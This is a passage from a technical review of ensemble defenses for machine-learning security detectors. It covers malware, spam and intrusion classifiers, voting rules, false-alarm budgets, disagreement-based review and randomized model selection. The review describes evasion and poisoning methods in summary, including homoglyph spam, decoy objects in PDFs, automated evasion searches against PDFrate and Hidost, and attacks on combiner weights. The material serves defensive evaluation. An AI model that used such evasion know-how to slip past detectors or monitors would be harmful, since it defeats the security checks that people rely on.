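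Perdisci and colleagues built eleven models that each count pairs of bytes a different distance apart, from neighbouring bytes to bytes with ten others between them. The 65,536 possible pairs are far too many features for a model to learn from easily, so they merged the pairs into 10 to 160 groups. The system flags a packet if most of the models classify it as abnormal. To evade it, an attacker must make the payload look normal at six or more of the eleven distances.

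They trained the models on one day of requests to their department's web server and measured false positives on the next four days, about 1.3 million packets. They also tested 18 attacks, including one blending attack designed to evade the version of PAYL that counts neighbouring pairs. They counted an attack as detected if the system flagged at least one of its packets.

The original PAYL caught 17 attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.15%, but caught the blending attack only when that rate rose to 4.02%. The version that counts pairs still missed the blending attack at a false-positive rate of 11%. The ensemble of SVMs caught 17 attacks with a false-positive rate below 0.004%, and all 18 at 0.49%. On this server, 0.49% would mean about 1,600 false alarms a day, compared with about 13,000 at 4.02%.

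However, they had also tried a simpler type of model, which measures how far a packet's counts are from their usual averages. One such model, using neighbouring pairs merged into ten groups, caught all 18 attacks at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. That is better than the ensemble, so the test doesn't show that several models are needed to catch this blending attack. Combining eleven of these simpler models worked worse than using the best one alone. They think the models made the same mistakes despite having different features.

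They argue that the ensemble is harder to evade mainly because, to look normal at all the distances, an attacker would have to copy the patterns of seven-byte sequences in normal traffic, while the existing attack copied only two-byte sequences. That does sound much harder, but they did not build an attack against the ensemble, and an attacker needs to fool only six of the models.

In *McPAD*, Ariu and Giacinto (2009) also built an ensemble of models trained only on normal traffic and tested it against more advanced blending attacks. They report that it still detected a relatively high share of these attacks in some cases, with few false positives. The qualifier "in some cases" suggests that using different views of the same payload can help, but that an attacker can sometimes imitate normal traffic in several views at once.

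### Many trees that are easy to evade

Random forests use both methods that Biggio and colleagues tested. Each tree learns from its own sample of the data and considers only random selections of the features. If this kind of variety were enough, random forests should be hard to evade.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found the opposite in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They trained several types of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then looked for the smallest change that would make each model misread an image. The models included a random forest of 80 trees and a set of 1,000 boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their error rates were 0.20% and 0.25%, respectively.

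A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.4, and outputs a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. In the worst case, finding an image that produces a particular output from such an ensemble is as hard as some of the most difficult problems in computing. But Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into a standard optimization problem, which existing software could solve for ordinary forests and boosted trees. This let them calculate exactly the smallest change to an image that would fool the ensemble, instead of relying on an attack that might miss it.

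The forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to evade by all four measures of the size of a change, which included the number of pixels changed and the total amount of change. Tiny changes were often enough. Even simple linear models with an error rate of 1.5% were harder to evade. A defender who chose by accuracy alone would have picked some of the models most vulnerable to evasion.

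These results on images of digits may not carry over to malware, though. For yes/no features, the only meaningful measure is the number of features changed, but the tree ensembles did badly on that too. Random forests did much better on Android malware in the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, but those attackers worked from a substitute model, while Kantchelian and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the target. These results don't rule out random forests for malware detection, but they do show that having many members doesn't guarantee robustness when the members all draw on the same features.

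In one comparison in the study, two linear models had the same accuracy, but the one trained to concentrate its weight on fewer pixels was much easier to evade, which supports the case for even weights.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to strengthen the boosted trees by training them on attacks. Before adding each new tree, they altered every training image to fool the trees built so far, changing at most 28 of its 784 pixels, and added the altered images to the training data with the correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the model was slightly more accurate than before, and fooling it required changing more pixels than fooling any of the other models. But it became easier to evade on the other three measures, because it was more exposed to small changes spread over many pixels.

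In *TREANT* (2019), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues instead define the attacker's abilities in advance and account for possible evasions each time they add a branch to a tree. On three public datasets, they report that the resulting ensembles were accurate and "nearly insensitive to evasion attacks". This result depends on how well the defined abilities match those of real attackers. Even so, training trees against evasion makes more sense than simply adding more of them.

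### Different algorithms and different sources

A defender can also train a neural network, a random forest and an SVM on the same features. The attacker doesn't have to change any new part of the input, but must find one combination of changes that evades all three models. This may or may not take more changes than evading one. Differences in design, features and training period only slightly hindered McFadden and colleagues' attack on malware detectors.

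Two different designs can also be about equally easy to evade. In Kantchelian and colleagues' digit experiments, a neural network and a model made of many linear classifiers had very similar robustness scores. An SVM with a curved boundary appeared hardest to evade. However, they had to use approximate attacks on the SVM and the neural network, which may have missed smaller changes that would have worked. They did not test whether the same altered images fooled several models, so their results can't replace a cross-evasion table.

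A defender can also train members on data from different places or periods. One spam filter might learn from a company's mail and another from a university's. If both use the same features, however, the scammer still edits the same words and addresses, and the filters differ only in how many points they assign. The substitutes that Demontis and colleagues trained on separate data worked well against their targets, which suggests that different training data alone adds little variety.

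Giving ensemble members different kinds of evidence is more promising. For example, one detector might examine a program's code while another monitors what the program does when it runs. Adding harmless code to the file could evade the first, but the second would still detect the program encrypting the user's documents. To evade both, the malware author has to disguise the file and change or delay what it does. If an attack evades only one detector, the two may also disagree, which a defender can treat as a warning.

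Even when models use different features, the way a system combines them can let an attacker succeed by fooling only one. Biggio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an impostor could get past a system that checked both a face and a fingerprint by faking just one of them. That can happen when a system adds up its scores, because a very good fake fingerprint can make up for a poor match on the face.

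### Bagging against planted training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data instead of disguising inputs to the trained classifier. A spammer might send harmless messages full of the words used in a planned scam, hoping the provider will add the messages to its training data as legitimate mail. A filter trained on that data would treat those words as less suspicious.

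*Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, treats planted data points as a kind of outlier, a point very unlike the rest. Bagging can reduce the influence of outliers because not every member trains on them. If a defender trains eleven members on full-size samples, a single planted email will be missing from about four of those samples on average. With samples 30% as large, it will be missing from about eight, so it won't affect most of the members' votes.

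This protection weakens as the attacker plants more emails. With ten planted emails and the smaller samples, only about 5% of members would train on none of them. Random sampling also doesn't lower the planted emails' average share of the data, so it can't do much against an attacker who controls much of the data. The defender can reduce that share by drawing the most unusual emails less often.

Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a detector of attacks against websites. They described it as a very promising defense but called their results preliminary. An attacker could get around the practice of drawing unusual samples less often by planting emails that closely resemble ordinary mail. Each such email would probably shift the filter less, so the attacker would need to plant more of them.

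## Combining the votes within a false-alarm budget

A defender with several different models needs a rule for combining their outputs into one verdict. The rule determines how many models an attacker has to fool, but it also affects the false-positive rate, and most operators can tolerate only so many false alarms.

### How many members the attacker must fool

Suppose five members all flag a malicious file. The attacker has to fool all five under the any-vote rule, but only three under the majority rule. Some systems require a unanimous vote to flag a file, so the attacker needs to fool only one member, whichever is weakest.

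A system can also average the members' scores. If each score is a probability and the threshold is 0.5, a file that scores 0.6 with four members and 0.05 with the fifth would pass, because its average is 0.49. As with the faked fingerprint, fooling one member thoroughly can be enough, so the number of members an attacker must fool isn't fixed.

A learned combiner is a model that takes the members' scores as input and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each. If it gives most of the weight to one member, the attacker may need to fool only that one.

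### What each rule does to false positives

Suppose each of the five members wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files, and they make these mistakes independently. The false-positive rate under the any-vote rule is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

An operator that scans 10 million benign files a day would get about 50,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from a single member. Under the majority rule, at least three members would have to wrongly flag the same file. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million, so the operator would get about one false alarm every ten days. Requiring a unanimous vote would produce practically none.

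To get the any-vote rule's false-positive rate back to 0.1%, the defender has to raise each member's threshold until the member wrongly flags only about 0.02% of benign files. Each member then misses more malware. If the scores of benign and malicious files follow bell curves of the same width, a member that catches 90% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches only 80% at 0.02%.

The majority rule has the opposite effect. Each member can wrongly flag 4.8% of benign files before the whole system's false-alarm rate reaches 0.1%, and under unanimity each can wrongly flag 25%. The defender can therefore set much lower thresholds.

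The next table compares the rules at the same overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, assuming the bell-curve model and independent errors. The first attack lowers a malicious file's score to that of an average benign file on three of the five members and doesn't affect the other two. The second lowers all five scores by the same moderate amount, enough to cut a single member's detection rate from 90% to 24%.

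| Rule | Caught when three members fail | Caught when all five weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Any-vote | 96% | 48% |
| Majority | 14% | 91% |
| Unanimity | 2% | 80% |
| Average score | 79% | 99% |

The any-vote rule does best against the first attack because one working member is enough to raise an alarm. Under the majority rule, the two working members need a third vote, which they rarely get. Against the second attack, few scores clear the strict thresholds that the any-vote rule needs, whereas averaging adds up the weak evidence from all five members. The any-vote rule therefore suits a defender who expects attacks to leave some members untouched, and averaging suits one who expects them to weaken every member a little.

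### When members make the same mistakes

Real models don't make their mistakes independently. A harmless installer that unpacks and runs other programs might look suspicious to all five members. Suppose a fifth of each member's false positives are files that all five flag, and the rest are independent. The any-vote rule would then cause about 42,000 false alarms a day instead of 50,000. The majority rule would cause about 2,000 a day instead of one every ten days. Requiring a unanimous vote would still cause about 2,000 a day, because all five members flag those files.

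The false-positive rate under the any-vote rule lies between the worst member's rate and the sum of all the members' rates. It is lower when members wrongly flag the same benign files, but that overlap may also mean the members are too similar to stop different attacks. The worst case is a set of models that flag different benign files but miss the same malicious ones, because the defender gets every member's false alarms and an attacker can still evade them all with one trick.

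Measuring the combined system's false positives is therefore safer than calculating them from the members' separate rates. This requires many benign files when the rates are low. In a sample of 100,000, a member with a true rate of 0.02% would flag about 20, but chance alone could easily make that 11 or 29.

### Voting on spam texts

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared the any-vote rule (which they call "minority" voting), the majority rule and unanimity ("consensus") on text messages. They built one set of ensembles from seven models published on Hugging Face and another from seven models they trained themselves. Their own models were BERT (a pretrained language model), fastText, an SVM, two other neural networks, an LSTM and a CNN, and two kinds of tree ensemble. They chose this mix because earlier research had found that an altered text often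 fools one model but not another, especially if the two split text into units differently.

They altered 300 spam messages in several ways. Some changes were visible, such as putting a space inside a common spam word. Others were invisible to the reader, such as replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets (homoglyphs). They sent test messages to an Android phone and an iPhone and confirmed that the homoglyphs arrived intact.

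Homoglyphs were the hardest change for most of the ensembles to handle. These are the shares of homoglyph spam that ensembles of their own models caught:

| Members | Any-vote | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% |
| Best five | 85.0% | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| All seven | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |

The best three were BERT, fastText and the LSTM, which on their own caught 41.3%, 33.4% and 72.4% of the homoglyph spam. Only the LSTM still worked fairly well under the attack. The any-vote rule is most useful in that situation, whereas under the majority rule the other two could outvote the LSTM. If the three had missed messages independently, the any-vote rule would have caught about 89%, so they shared some weaknesses but not many. The SVM and the two tree ensembles each caught less than 14%, which explains why larger ensembles did so much worse under the majority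 rule.

However, the any-vote rule produced many false alarms. It wrongly flagged 2.86% of legitimate messages with the best three members and 11.36% with all seven. The 11.36% is hard to explain, because the seven members' individual false-alarm rates add up to only 6.4%, and an any-vote rule can't exceed that sum on the same messages. At least one of the published rates must be wrong or come from different data or different versions of the models.

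A single bad member can sharply raise an ensemble's false-positive rate. In the published models, expanding the ensemble from the best three members to the best five raised the rate from 0.82% to 13.80%. One of the two new members had a false-positive rate of 13.02% on its own. The other had a rate of only 0.52% and caught 70.9% of the homoglyph spam by itself. Adding only that member to the original three would have raised detection from 45.2% to at least 70.9%, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.34%. All five together caught 81.9%.

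Salman and colleagues also trained BERT on altered messages. One version, trained on inserted letters and invisible characters but not on homoglyphs, caught 79.7% of the homoglyph spam. An any-vote ensemble of this version, fastText and the LSTM caught 88.6%. But another version of BERT, trained on every kind of change, caught 99.5% on its own. It also had fewer false positives, which matter more when spam is rare. The last column below assumes that 5% of messages are spam.

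| Detector | Homoglyph spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all the changes | 99.5% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Any vote of three, with the partly trained BERT | 88.6% | 2.94% | 36% |
| Any vote of all seven original models | 85.0% | 11.36% | 68% |

If the defender already knows the attack, training one model on it seems to work better than voting. The ensemble is more useful as protection against kinds of attack missing from the training data.

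For one-time passwords and bank alerts, Salman and colleagues recommend the majority rule or unanimity, because a blocked message can lock someone out of an account. With their best three models, any two votes must include one from BERT or fastText, which wrongly flag 0.30% and 0.34%. The majority rule can therefore wrongly flag at most 0.64%, but it misses more than half of the homoglyph spam. They recommend five or seven members and the any-vote rule only for channels that carry mostly marketing.

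These tests favour the any-vote rule because each rule ran at whatever false-positive rate it happened to produce. The stricter rules could have used lower thresholds within the same false-alarm budget, but the tests didn't adjust for this. The tests also used only one kind of change at a time, and a spammer could combine homoglyphs with other edits to beat the LSTM as well.

### Voting on network traffic

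Ensembles did less well in Alatawi (2026), *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. Alatawi used about 6.3 million records of network connections, 18% of them from attacks, and altered the attack records with eight evasion methods, using a neural network as the substitute model. Alatawi then tested 15 detectors, including that network, on the altered records. Nine of the detectors that did best on unaltered data were also members of three ensembles. One used the majority rule (hard voting), one averaged the members' probabilities (soft voting) and one used a learned combiner.

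With the altered records included, the three ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic let through. Two of the ensembles' members scored higher alone, LightGBM (a set of boosted trees) at 0.91 and a small neural network at 0.89. The altered records evaded hard voting 60% of the time, soft voting 55% and the learned combiner 52%.

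Some of LightGBM's lead probably came from a looser threshold. Its scores on unaltered data imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of normal traffic, compared with about 1% for the small neural network. The neural network's result is therefore stronger evidence that voting didn't help here.

Success rates varied widely around the average. Two methods that follow the substitute's gradient, PGD and FGSM, evaded the ensembles up to 98% and 95% of the time, while two others succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time. Majority voting tends to widen such differences. If an attack has an 85% chance of fooling each of nine members independently, it has a 99% chance of fooling at least five. If the chance for each member is 20%, the chance of fooling at least five is only 2%. The three strongest methods typically evaded single detectors between 82% and 88% of the time, so they were likely to fool a majority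 of members at once. The attacker also had an advantage because the substitute was one of the nine members.

Alatawi then trained the individual models on altered records, with "adversarial" as a third label alongside "normal" and "attack". The average attack success rate fell from 56% to 25%, although the starting figure in the abstract is 41%. However, one attack method succeeded 39% of the time against the newly trained models, compared with 9% against the ordinary ensembles.

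The best result came from a new ensemble made entirely of LightGBM models, trained in the same way and combined by bagging and boosting. Only 3% of the altered records evaded it, and its balanced accuracy was 0.98 over the three labels. Most of this improvement seems to come from the training. A single LightGBM model with the same training scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with resistance to evasion, compared with 0.98 for the ensemble and an average of 0.74 for the ordinary voting ensembles.

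However, the training and test records came from the same eight evasion methods, and a separate classifier identified the method behind a record 97% of the time. The new ensemble may have learned to spot these methods, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to its performance against new ones. Alatawi also altered the recorded features directly, without producing real traffic that had those features.

### Attacking the weights

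The learned combiner did slightly better than the other two rules in Alatawi's tests, but learned weights can also help an attacker. Suppose a harmful post scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with three detectors, because the author has edited it to fool the third. With equal weights the average is 0.6, and the system flags the post. Now suppose the combiner learned from ordinary posts that the third detector is the most accurate, and gives it 60% of the weight and the others 20% each. The average falls to 0.4, and the system doesn't flag the post.

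Some combiners reweight their members for each input based on the members' scores. An attacker can then look for edits that shift weight towards a member that is already fooled, as well as edits that fool more members.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that earlier studies trained the members on attacks but not the component that sets their weights. That component may then give the most weight to the members that are easiest to fool. A common method is to trust the most confident member, but this is risky because an attack can make a model confidently wrong.

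Their own system uses five language models to detect harmful posts. Another language model first rewrites each post several times without changing its meaning, and the five detectors score every version. A small neural network then assigns a weight to each score. The weighting starts from the assumption that a detector is less reliable if its scores vary a lot between versions with the same meaning. This should help against an edit that fools a detector only with one exact wording. But a detector fooled on every version would have steady scores and could keep its weight.

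Chai and colleagues trained the detectors and the weighting network in turn on attacked posts. They used separate data for each, because detectors look more reliable than they really are when tested on their own training posts. On tweets labelled as rumours or not, the system was 85.6% accurate under three familiar kinds of attack and 82.9% accurate under a new one. Without training on attacks, these figures fell to 81.7% and 79.3%.

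That comparison removed the training from both the detectors and the weighting network, so it doesn't isolate the weights' contribution. A version with only the detectors trained on attacks also did worse than the full system, which is better evidence that the weights need protecting too. The choice of weighting method mattered less. Giving more weight to confident predictions lowered accuracy against the familiar attacks by less than one percentage point and raised the new attack's success rate from 13.2% to 15.3%.

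All four attack methods altered the text to change the verdict, and none targeted the weights. An attack designed to exploit the weighting network might do more damage. Dropping the ensemble would have reduced accuracy more than using a simpler weighting method. RoBERTa, one of the five detectors, was only 78.9% accurate under the familiar attacks when used alone on the rewritten posts.

### Adding a model of what is normal

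A combiner can also learn what benign inputs look like instead of which members to trust. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) proposed such a design in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*.

A two-class classifier learns to separate benign examples from malicious ones. It is not trained to label unfamiliar inputs as malicious, so an attacker may be able to evade it with a file unlike anything in the training data. A one-class model trained only on benign inputs, like the payload detectors, would flag that file, but it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs because it learns nothing from known malware.

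The 2015 design has three members: a two-class classifier, a one-class model of benign inputs and a one-class model of malicious inputs. Another one-class model combines their scores by learning which combinations are typical of benign inputs. The system flags any input whose combination is too unusual.

This makes it harder to get past the system by pushing one score down as far as possible, because all three scores have to look normal together. A spammer might stuff a message with so many harmless words that its two-class score is far lower than that of real mail. Averaging the scores would help this message get through, whereas the one-class combiner can flag it because such a low score is unusual.

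Biggio and colleagues tested the design on spam and malicious PDF files. They simulated attackers who knew everything about the system and attackers who built a substitute from a training set one fifth the size. They judged each system by its average detection rate at false-positive rates up to 1%. They report that the design improved security against evasion without significantly reducing accuracy when there was no attack. However, a 1% limit is ten times the 0.1% budget in the earlier example, and would allow 100,000 false alarms a day on 10 million benign files.

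The design also depends on malicious inputs being hard to disguise as normal ones. The blending attacks on network payloads show that attackers can sometimes disguise them, and a spammer might do so by writing a scam in the style of an ordinary business email. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020), in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection through one-and-a-half-class multiple classification*, later adapted the design to detect doctored images, aiming to resist attackers who know exactly how the detector works.

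## Treating disagreement between models as a warning

A voting rule labels every input malicious or benign, even when the members split almost evenly. A defender can add a third verdict, "uncertain", for these close votes and send the inputs to a slower check, such as a human analyst or a sandbox, which opens the file on an isolated machine and records what it does. The method relies on evasive files fooling some members but not others.

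### The agreement score

Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), call this mutual agreement analysis. They define the agreement between members as

A = |v − 0.5| × 2

where v is the share of members that vote malicious. A is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. In most of their tests they required agreement of at least 50%, which puts the two cut-offs at 25% and 75% of the votes. With 100 decision trees, that gives:

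| Trees voting malicious | Agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 92% | Malicious |
| 62 | 24% | Uncertain |
| 38 | 24% | Uncertain |
| 12 | 76% | Benign |

Suppose 96 trees initially vote that a malicious PDF is malicious. An attacker has to change 46 of those votes to get it past a majority vote, and 71 to get a benign verdict under the new rule.

Most of the protection against evasion comes from the lower cut-off. A defender could get the same protection by lowering the ordinary threshold from 50% to 25%, but would then block many more benign files. With the uncertain verdict, those files go to review instead. Because of the upper cut-off, benign files that a modest majority of the trees wrongly flag also go to review instead of being blocked.

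### Results on PDFs

Smutz and Stavrou tested the idea on PDFrate, their detector of malicious PDFs. It is a random forest of 1,000 trees that uses 202 features of a document's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects. They trained one version on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 documents, and another on a university collection of over 100,000 whose contents they kept private.

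They first ran both versions on 100,000 PDFs from a real network's web and email traffic, 273 of them malicious. The university version left 0.46% of the benign files uncertain and labelled all the malicious files correctly. The Contagio version left 1.6% of the benign files uncertain, along with 19 malicious ones. The paper's headline figure of 0.2% matches the result for a Contagio version retrained on another 10,000 documents from the same network, so a defender should expect a higher share of uncertain files before training on local traffic.

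They then tried nine kinds of evasive file, with 100 files of each. Six came from Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. Their program, Mimicus, adds decoy objects that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. The other three came from Maiorca and colleagues, who hid malicious content inside benign PDFs while changing as little as possible. These are the results for the Contagio version:

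| Attack | Pass a majority vote | Pass with the uncertain verdict | Marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys; attacker knows the features | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Decoys; features and learning algorithm | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Decoys; features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 |
| Decoys; all three | 95 | 33 | 67 |
| Gradient attack on a substitute SVM; features | 99 | 7 | 93 |
| The same; features and training data | 99 | 4 | 95 |
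| Program hidden in a benign PDF | 99 | 77 | 23 |
| PDF hidden in a benign PDF | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Script hidden in a benign PDF | 97 | 30 | 70 |

A majority vote would have let through 820 of the 900 files, and the uncertain verdict reduced that to 263. The uncertain verdict worked much better against decoys than against hidden content. *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015) reports that Mimicus could alter only 68 of the 202 features. One likely reason for the difference is that the trees could still use the features Mimicus couldn't alter.

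The university version let through none of the files with hidden programs or scripts, but it still let through 81 of the 100 with a hidden PDF. The hidden PDF was in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate doesn't unpack, so most of the trees agreed that the document was harmless. Once Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file, at least 97% of the trees in both versions flagged it. Unpacking files before scanning them would therefore have helped more than any change to the cut-offs.

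### Results on unfamiliar Android malware

Disagreement can also reveal malware that is simply new. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest on the Drebin data using 891 features. They removed one malware family at a time from the training set and tested the forest on that family. On average, the forest marked 75.2% of the omitted family's samples as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious. The original Drebin detector, a single linear SVM, flagged 50.6%.

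That comparison overstates the forest's advantage, because the forest also flagged more benign apps. In the ordinary test it marked about 4.5% of them uncertain and 0.35% malicious, while the SVM's false-positive rate was 1%. An SVM with a lower threshold would also have caught more of the new malware. For two of the 20 families, the forest classified most samples as benign. The features couldn't reliably identify one of these families, and the other was too different from the malware in the training set.

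### Why the members need different features

Smutz and Stavrou also tested which kind of variety among models produces useful disagreement. Under the gradient attack from Mimicus, a single SVM had given the malicious files an average 8.9% probability of being malicious. Smutz and Stavrou replaced it with 100 SVMs that voted, and varied how many features and how much training data each one used.

| What each SVM gets | Benign files labelled benign (of 100) | Attack files marked uncertain or malicious (of 200) |
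|---|---|---|
| 5% of the features | 2 | 199 |
| 7.5% of the features | 41 | 200 |
| 10% of the features | 93 | 191 |
| 12.5% of the features | 94 | 6 |
| All features, 12.5% to 100% of the training data | 100 | 0 |

Resampling the training data didn't help, because each SVM still used every feature and the same edits fooled nearly all of them. When each SVM instead used a random tenth of the features, an attacker would have had to imitate benign documents across most of the feature set to win enough votes.

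The range that worked was very narrow, though. Raising the share of features from 10% to 12.5% cut the number of attack files caught from 191 to 6. A defender would need realistic attack files to find the right setting, and a new attack might require a different one.

The attack files were also built to fool a single SVM, not the ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou argue that an ensemble has no single predictable boundary to attack, and that a random forest's boundary is too complex for a gradient attack. But Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search for the smallest change needs no gradients, and an attacker who knows the forest could use it to look for a file that gets fewer than 25% of the votes.

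### Aiming for agreement

All nine kinds of evasive file were older than the uncertain verdict, so nobody had designed them to get below its lower cut-off. An attacker who knows about the cut-off can keep editing a file until most members classify it as benign.

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, published at the same conference, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) show how easily such a search can run. Their program takes a malicious PDF and randomly deletes objects, inserts new ones or replaces existing ones, using objects taken from three benign PDFs. It runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it still tries to contact the same web addresses, gets the detector's score for it, and builds the next generation from the most promising variants. They tested the program on 500 malicious files against a public copy of PDFrate and against Hidost, an SVM-based detector designed to resist evasion.

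For each detector, the search found working variants of all 500 files that evaded detection. On one desktop computer, it took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost. Some files needed hundreds of edits to evade PDFrate, but 162 needed only one, such as inserting pages from a benign document.

Many of the PDFrate variants would probably have been marked uncertain, since the search stopped once the score fell below 0.5. In the example that Xu and colleagues analyse in detail, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, which means an agreement of only 14%. It's hard to say how many others would have landed in the uncertain range, because one edit can change many features and push the score well below 0.5. (Hidost outputs a distance from its boundary instead of a share of votes, so these cut-offs don't apply to it.)

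However, the search could have used a lower threshold. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, a talk by Evans, Xu and Qi (2017), discussed Smutz and Stavrou's proposal as a possible defense and then showed variants found with the threshold at 0.25. A file that scores below 0.25 gets a benign verdict and never reaches review.

The same talk includes a clearer test of an attacker who tries to avoid disagreement, though on images. The defense runs one model on an image and on simplified copies of it, and treats a large difference between the answers as a warning. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of successful attacks while wrongly flagging about 4% of ordinary images. Attacks that were also designed to keep the answers close together succeeded 64% of the time.

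Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding the exact scores, which guide Xu and colleagues' search, but that may not be enough. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presents a search that needs only an accept-or-reject answer, and reports that the search evaded PDFrate and Hidost with every file in its test set. If attackers can tell when a file has gone to review, perhaps because it arrives late, a third verdict could even help such a search by showing them that their edits have begun to work.

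An attack can make the models in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer even when the attacker isn't aiming for agreement. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested ensembles of neural networks that used the same features and differed mainly in their random starting weights. One ensemble based on Drebin's features caught 96% of malicious apps before an attack. After a strong transfer attack, it caught none of 1,100 and classified them all as benign with almost no uncertainty, so no reasonable uncertainty cut-off would have sent them to review.

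An ensemble that used each program's sequence of instructions still caught 90.6% of the same apps, because the attack had targeted other features. Running both ensembles would therefore have produced the disagreement that neither produced alone. But when Li and colleagues tested a detector with five kinds of features, some overlapping with Drebin's, it also caught none.

The results were similar for the two PDF detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two of the 500 files, while those made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388. Reviewing every file on which the two disagreed would have caught nearly all the attacks on PDFrate but fewer than a quarter of those on Hidost, so an attacker who knew this would develop variants against Hidost.

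More recent work has tended to test on unfamiliar malware rather than against attackers who try to make the models agree. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks to reject doubtful verdicts, and reports that this removed more errors when the test files differed from the training data. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to several language-model agents that each examine a file. In its case study of a new variant of the LockBit ransomware, one agent judged the file malicious, one suspicious and one benign, so the system marked it uncertain. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single file that nobody had edited to make the agents agree.

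### Keeping the review queue manageable

Reviewers have to be able to handle the daily number of uncertain files, which is the uncertain share multiplied by the daily volume. The table below applies the university version's results to a million benign PDFs a day. The last column uses the 100 decoy files that Smutz and Stavrou made with full knowledge of the Contagio version.

| Votes that count as uncertain | Benign files to review per day | Attack files that pass |
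|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
| 40% to 60% | 1,470 | 31% |
| 35% to 65% | 2,560 | 12% |
| 25% to 75% | 4,560 | 7% |
| 10% to 90% | 12,700 | 0% |

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each file can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so the standard cut-offs would require 95 analysts. A sandbox is much faster. Xu and colleagues tested about 1,000 files an hour on one desktop, or 24,000 a day, enough to cover even the widest range in the table.

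But a sandbox can miss malware too. When choosing test files, Xu and colleagues had 9,688 malicious PDFs whose code appeared to use the network. Only 1,414 did so in their sandbox. They say this was partly because the sandbox simulated the network imperfectly, and some of the malware may also have detected the sandbox. A person may still need to check a file that does nothing suspicious there.

Reviewers will also find very little malware on an ordinary day. In the traffic test, all 455 files that the university version left uncertain were benign, as were about 99% of those the Contagio version left uncertain. Reviewers could easily start approving files without much thought.

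Smutz and Stavrou are more optimistic, because each reviewed file can improve the detector. In a separate sample of 10,000 documents, 200 scored above the lower cut-off on the Contagio version. Adding those 200 to its training data, with correct labels, cut the uncertain share of benign files from 1.6% to 0.21%. Adding 7,500 randomly chosen documents instead cut it to 0.22%.

But the queue gives attackers a new target. If a team can review 5,000 files a day and already gets 4,560, an attacker can overload it by sending about 450 unusual but harmless PDFs. The operator must then either delay legitimate files or release some without review. Attackers can also try to poison the training data through the queue, although reviewers limit the damage if they label the files correctly.

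A defender can instead fix the review workload and adjust the cut-off to meet it. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, simulated this for ten Android malware classifiers, most of them single models, over 30 months. Each month they set the cut-off at the level that would have sent an average of 400 apps a month to review over the previous six months. The actual number could differ from 400 as the apps changed. Monthly arrivals ranged from 5,600 down to 1,700 apps, so a quota of 400 averaged 11.7% of all apps.

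For most of the classifiers, sending the apps with the least certain classifications to review lowered the F1 score on the rest. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are really malicious.) Many of the apps sent to review had been correctly flagged, while some misclassified apps were left out because they had been classified with high confidence. An analyst could still confirm the correctly flagged apps, so the lower score doesn't by itself mean that more malware got through. The high-confidence mistakes are more worrying because they are never sent to review, even if the defender hires more analysts.

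## Choosing at random which model answers

A voting system runs every member on every input, so the attacker knows in advance which models an input has to evade. A randomized detector can instead run just one model, drawn at random from a pool for each input. Even an attacker who knows every model in the pool and how often each is used has to finish the input without knowing which one will classify it.

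### The choice as a game

Suppose a defender has two models, A and B, and an attacker can alter malware in three ways. The table shows how often each attack succeeds.

| Attack | Evades A | Evades B | Evades an even random mix | Evades both (any-vote rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 90% | 20% | 55% | 10% to 20% |
| Made for B | 30% | 80% | 55% | 10% to 30% |
| Made for both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% to 75% |

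When only the first two attacks are available and the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses the first attack and succeeds 90% of the time. If the defender always uses B, the attacker chooses the second and succeeds 80% of the time, so B is the better single model.

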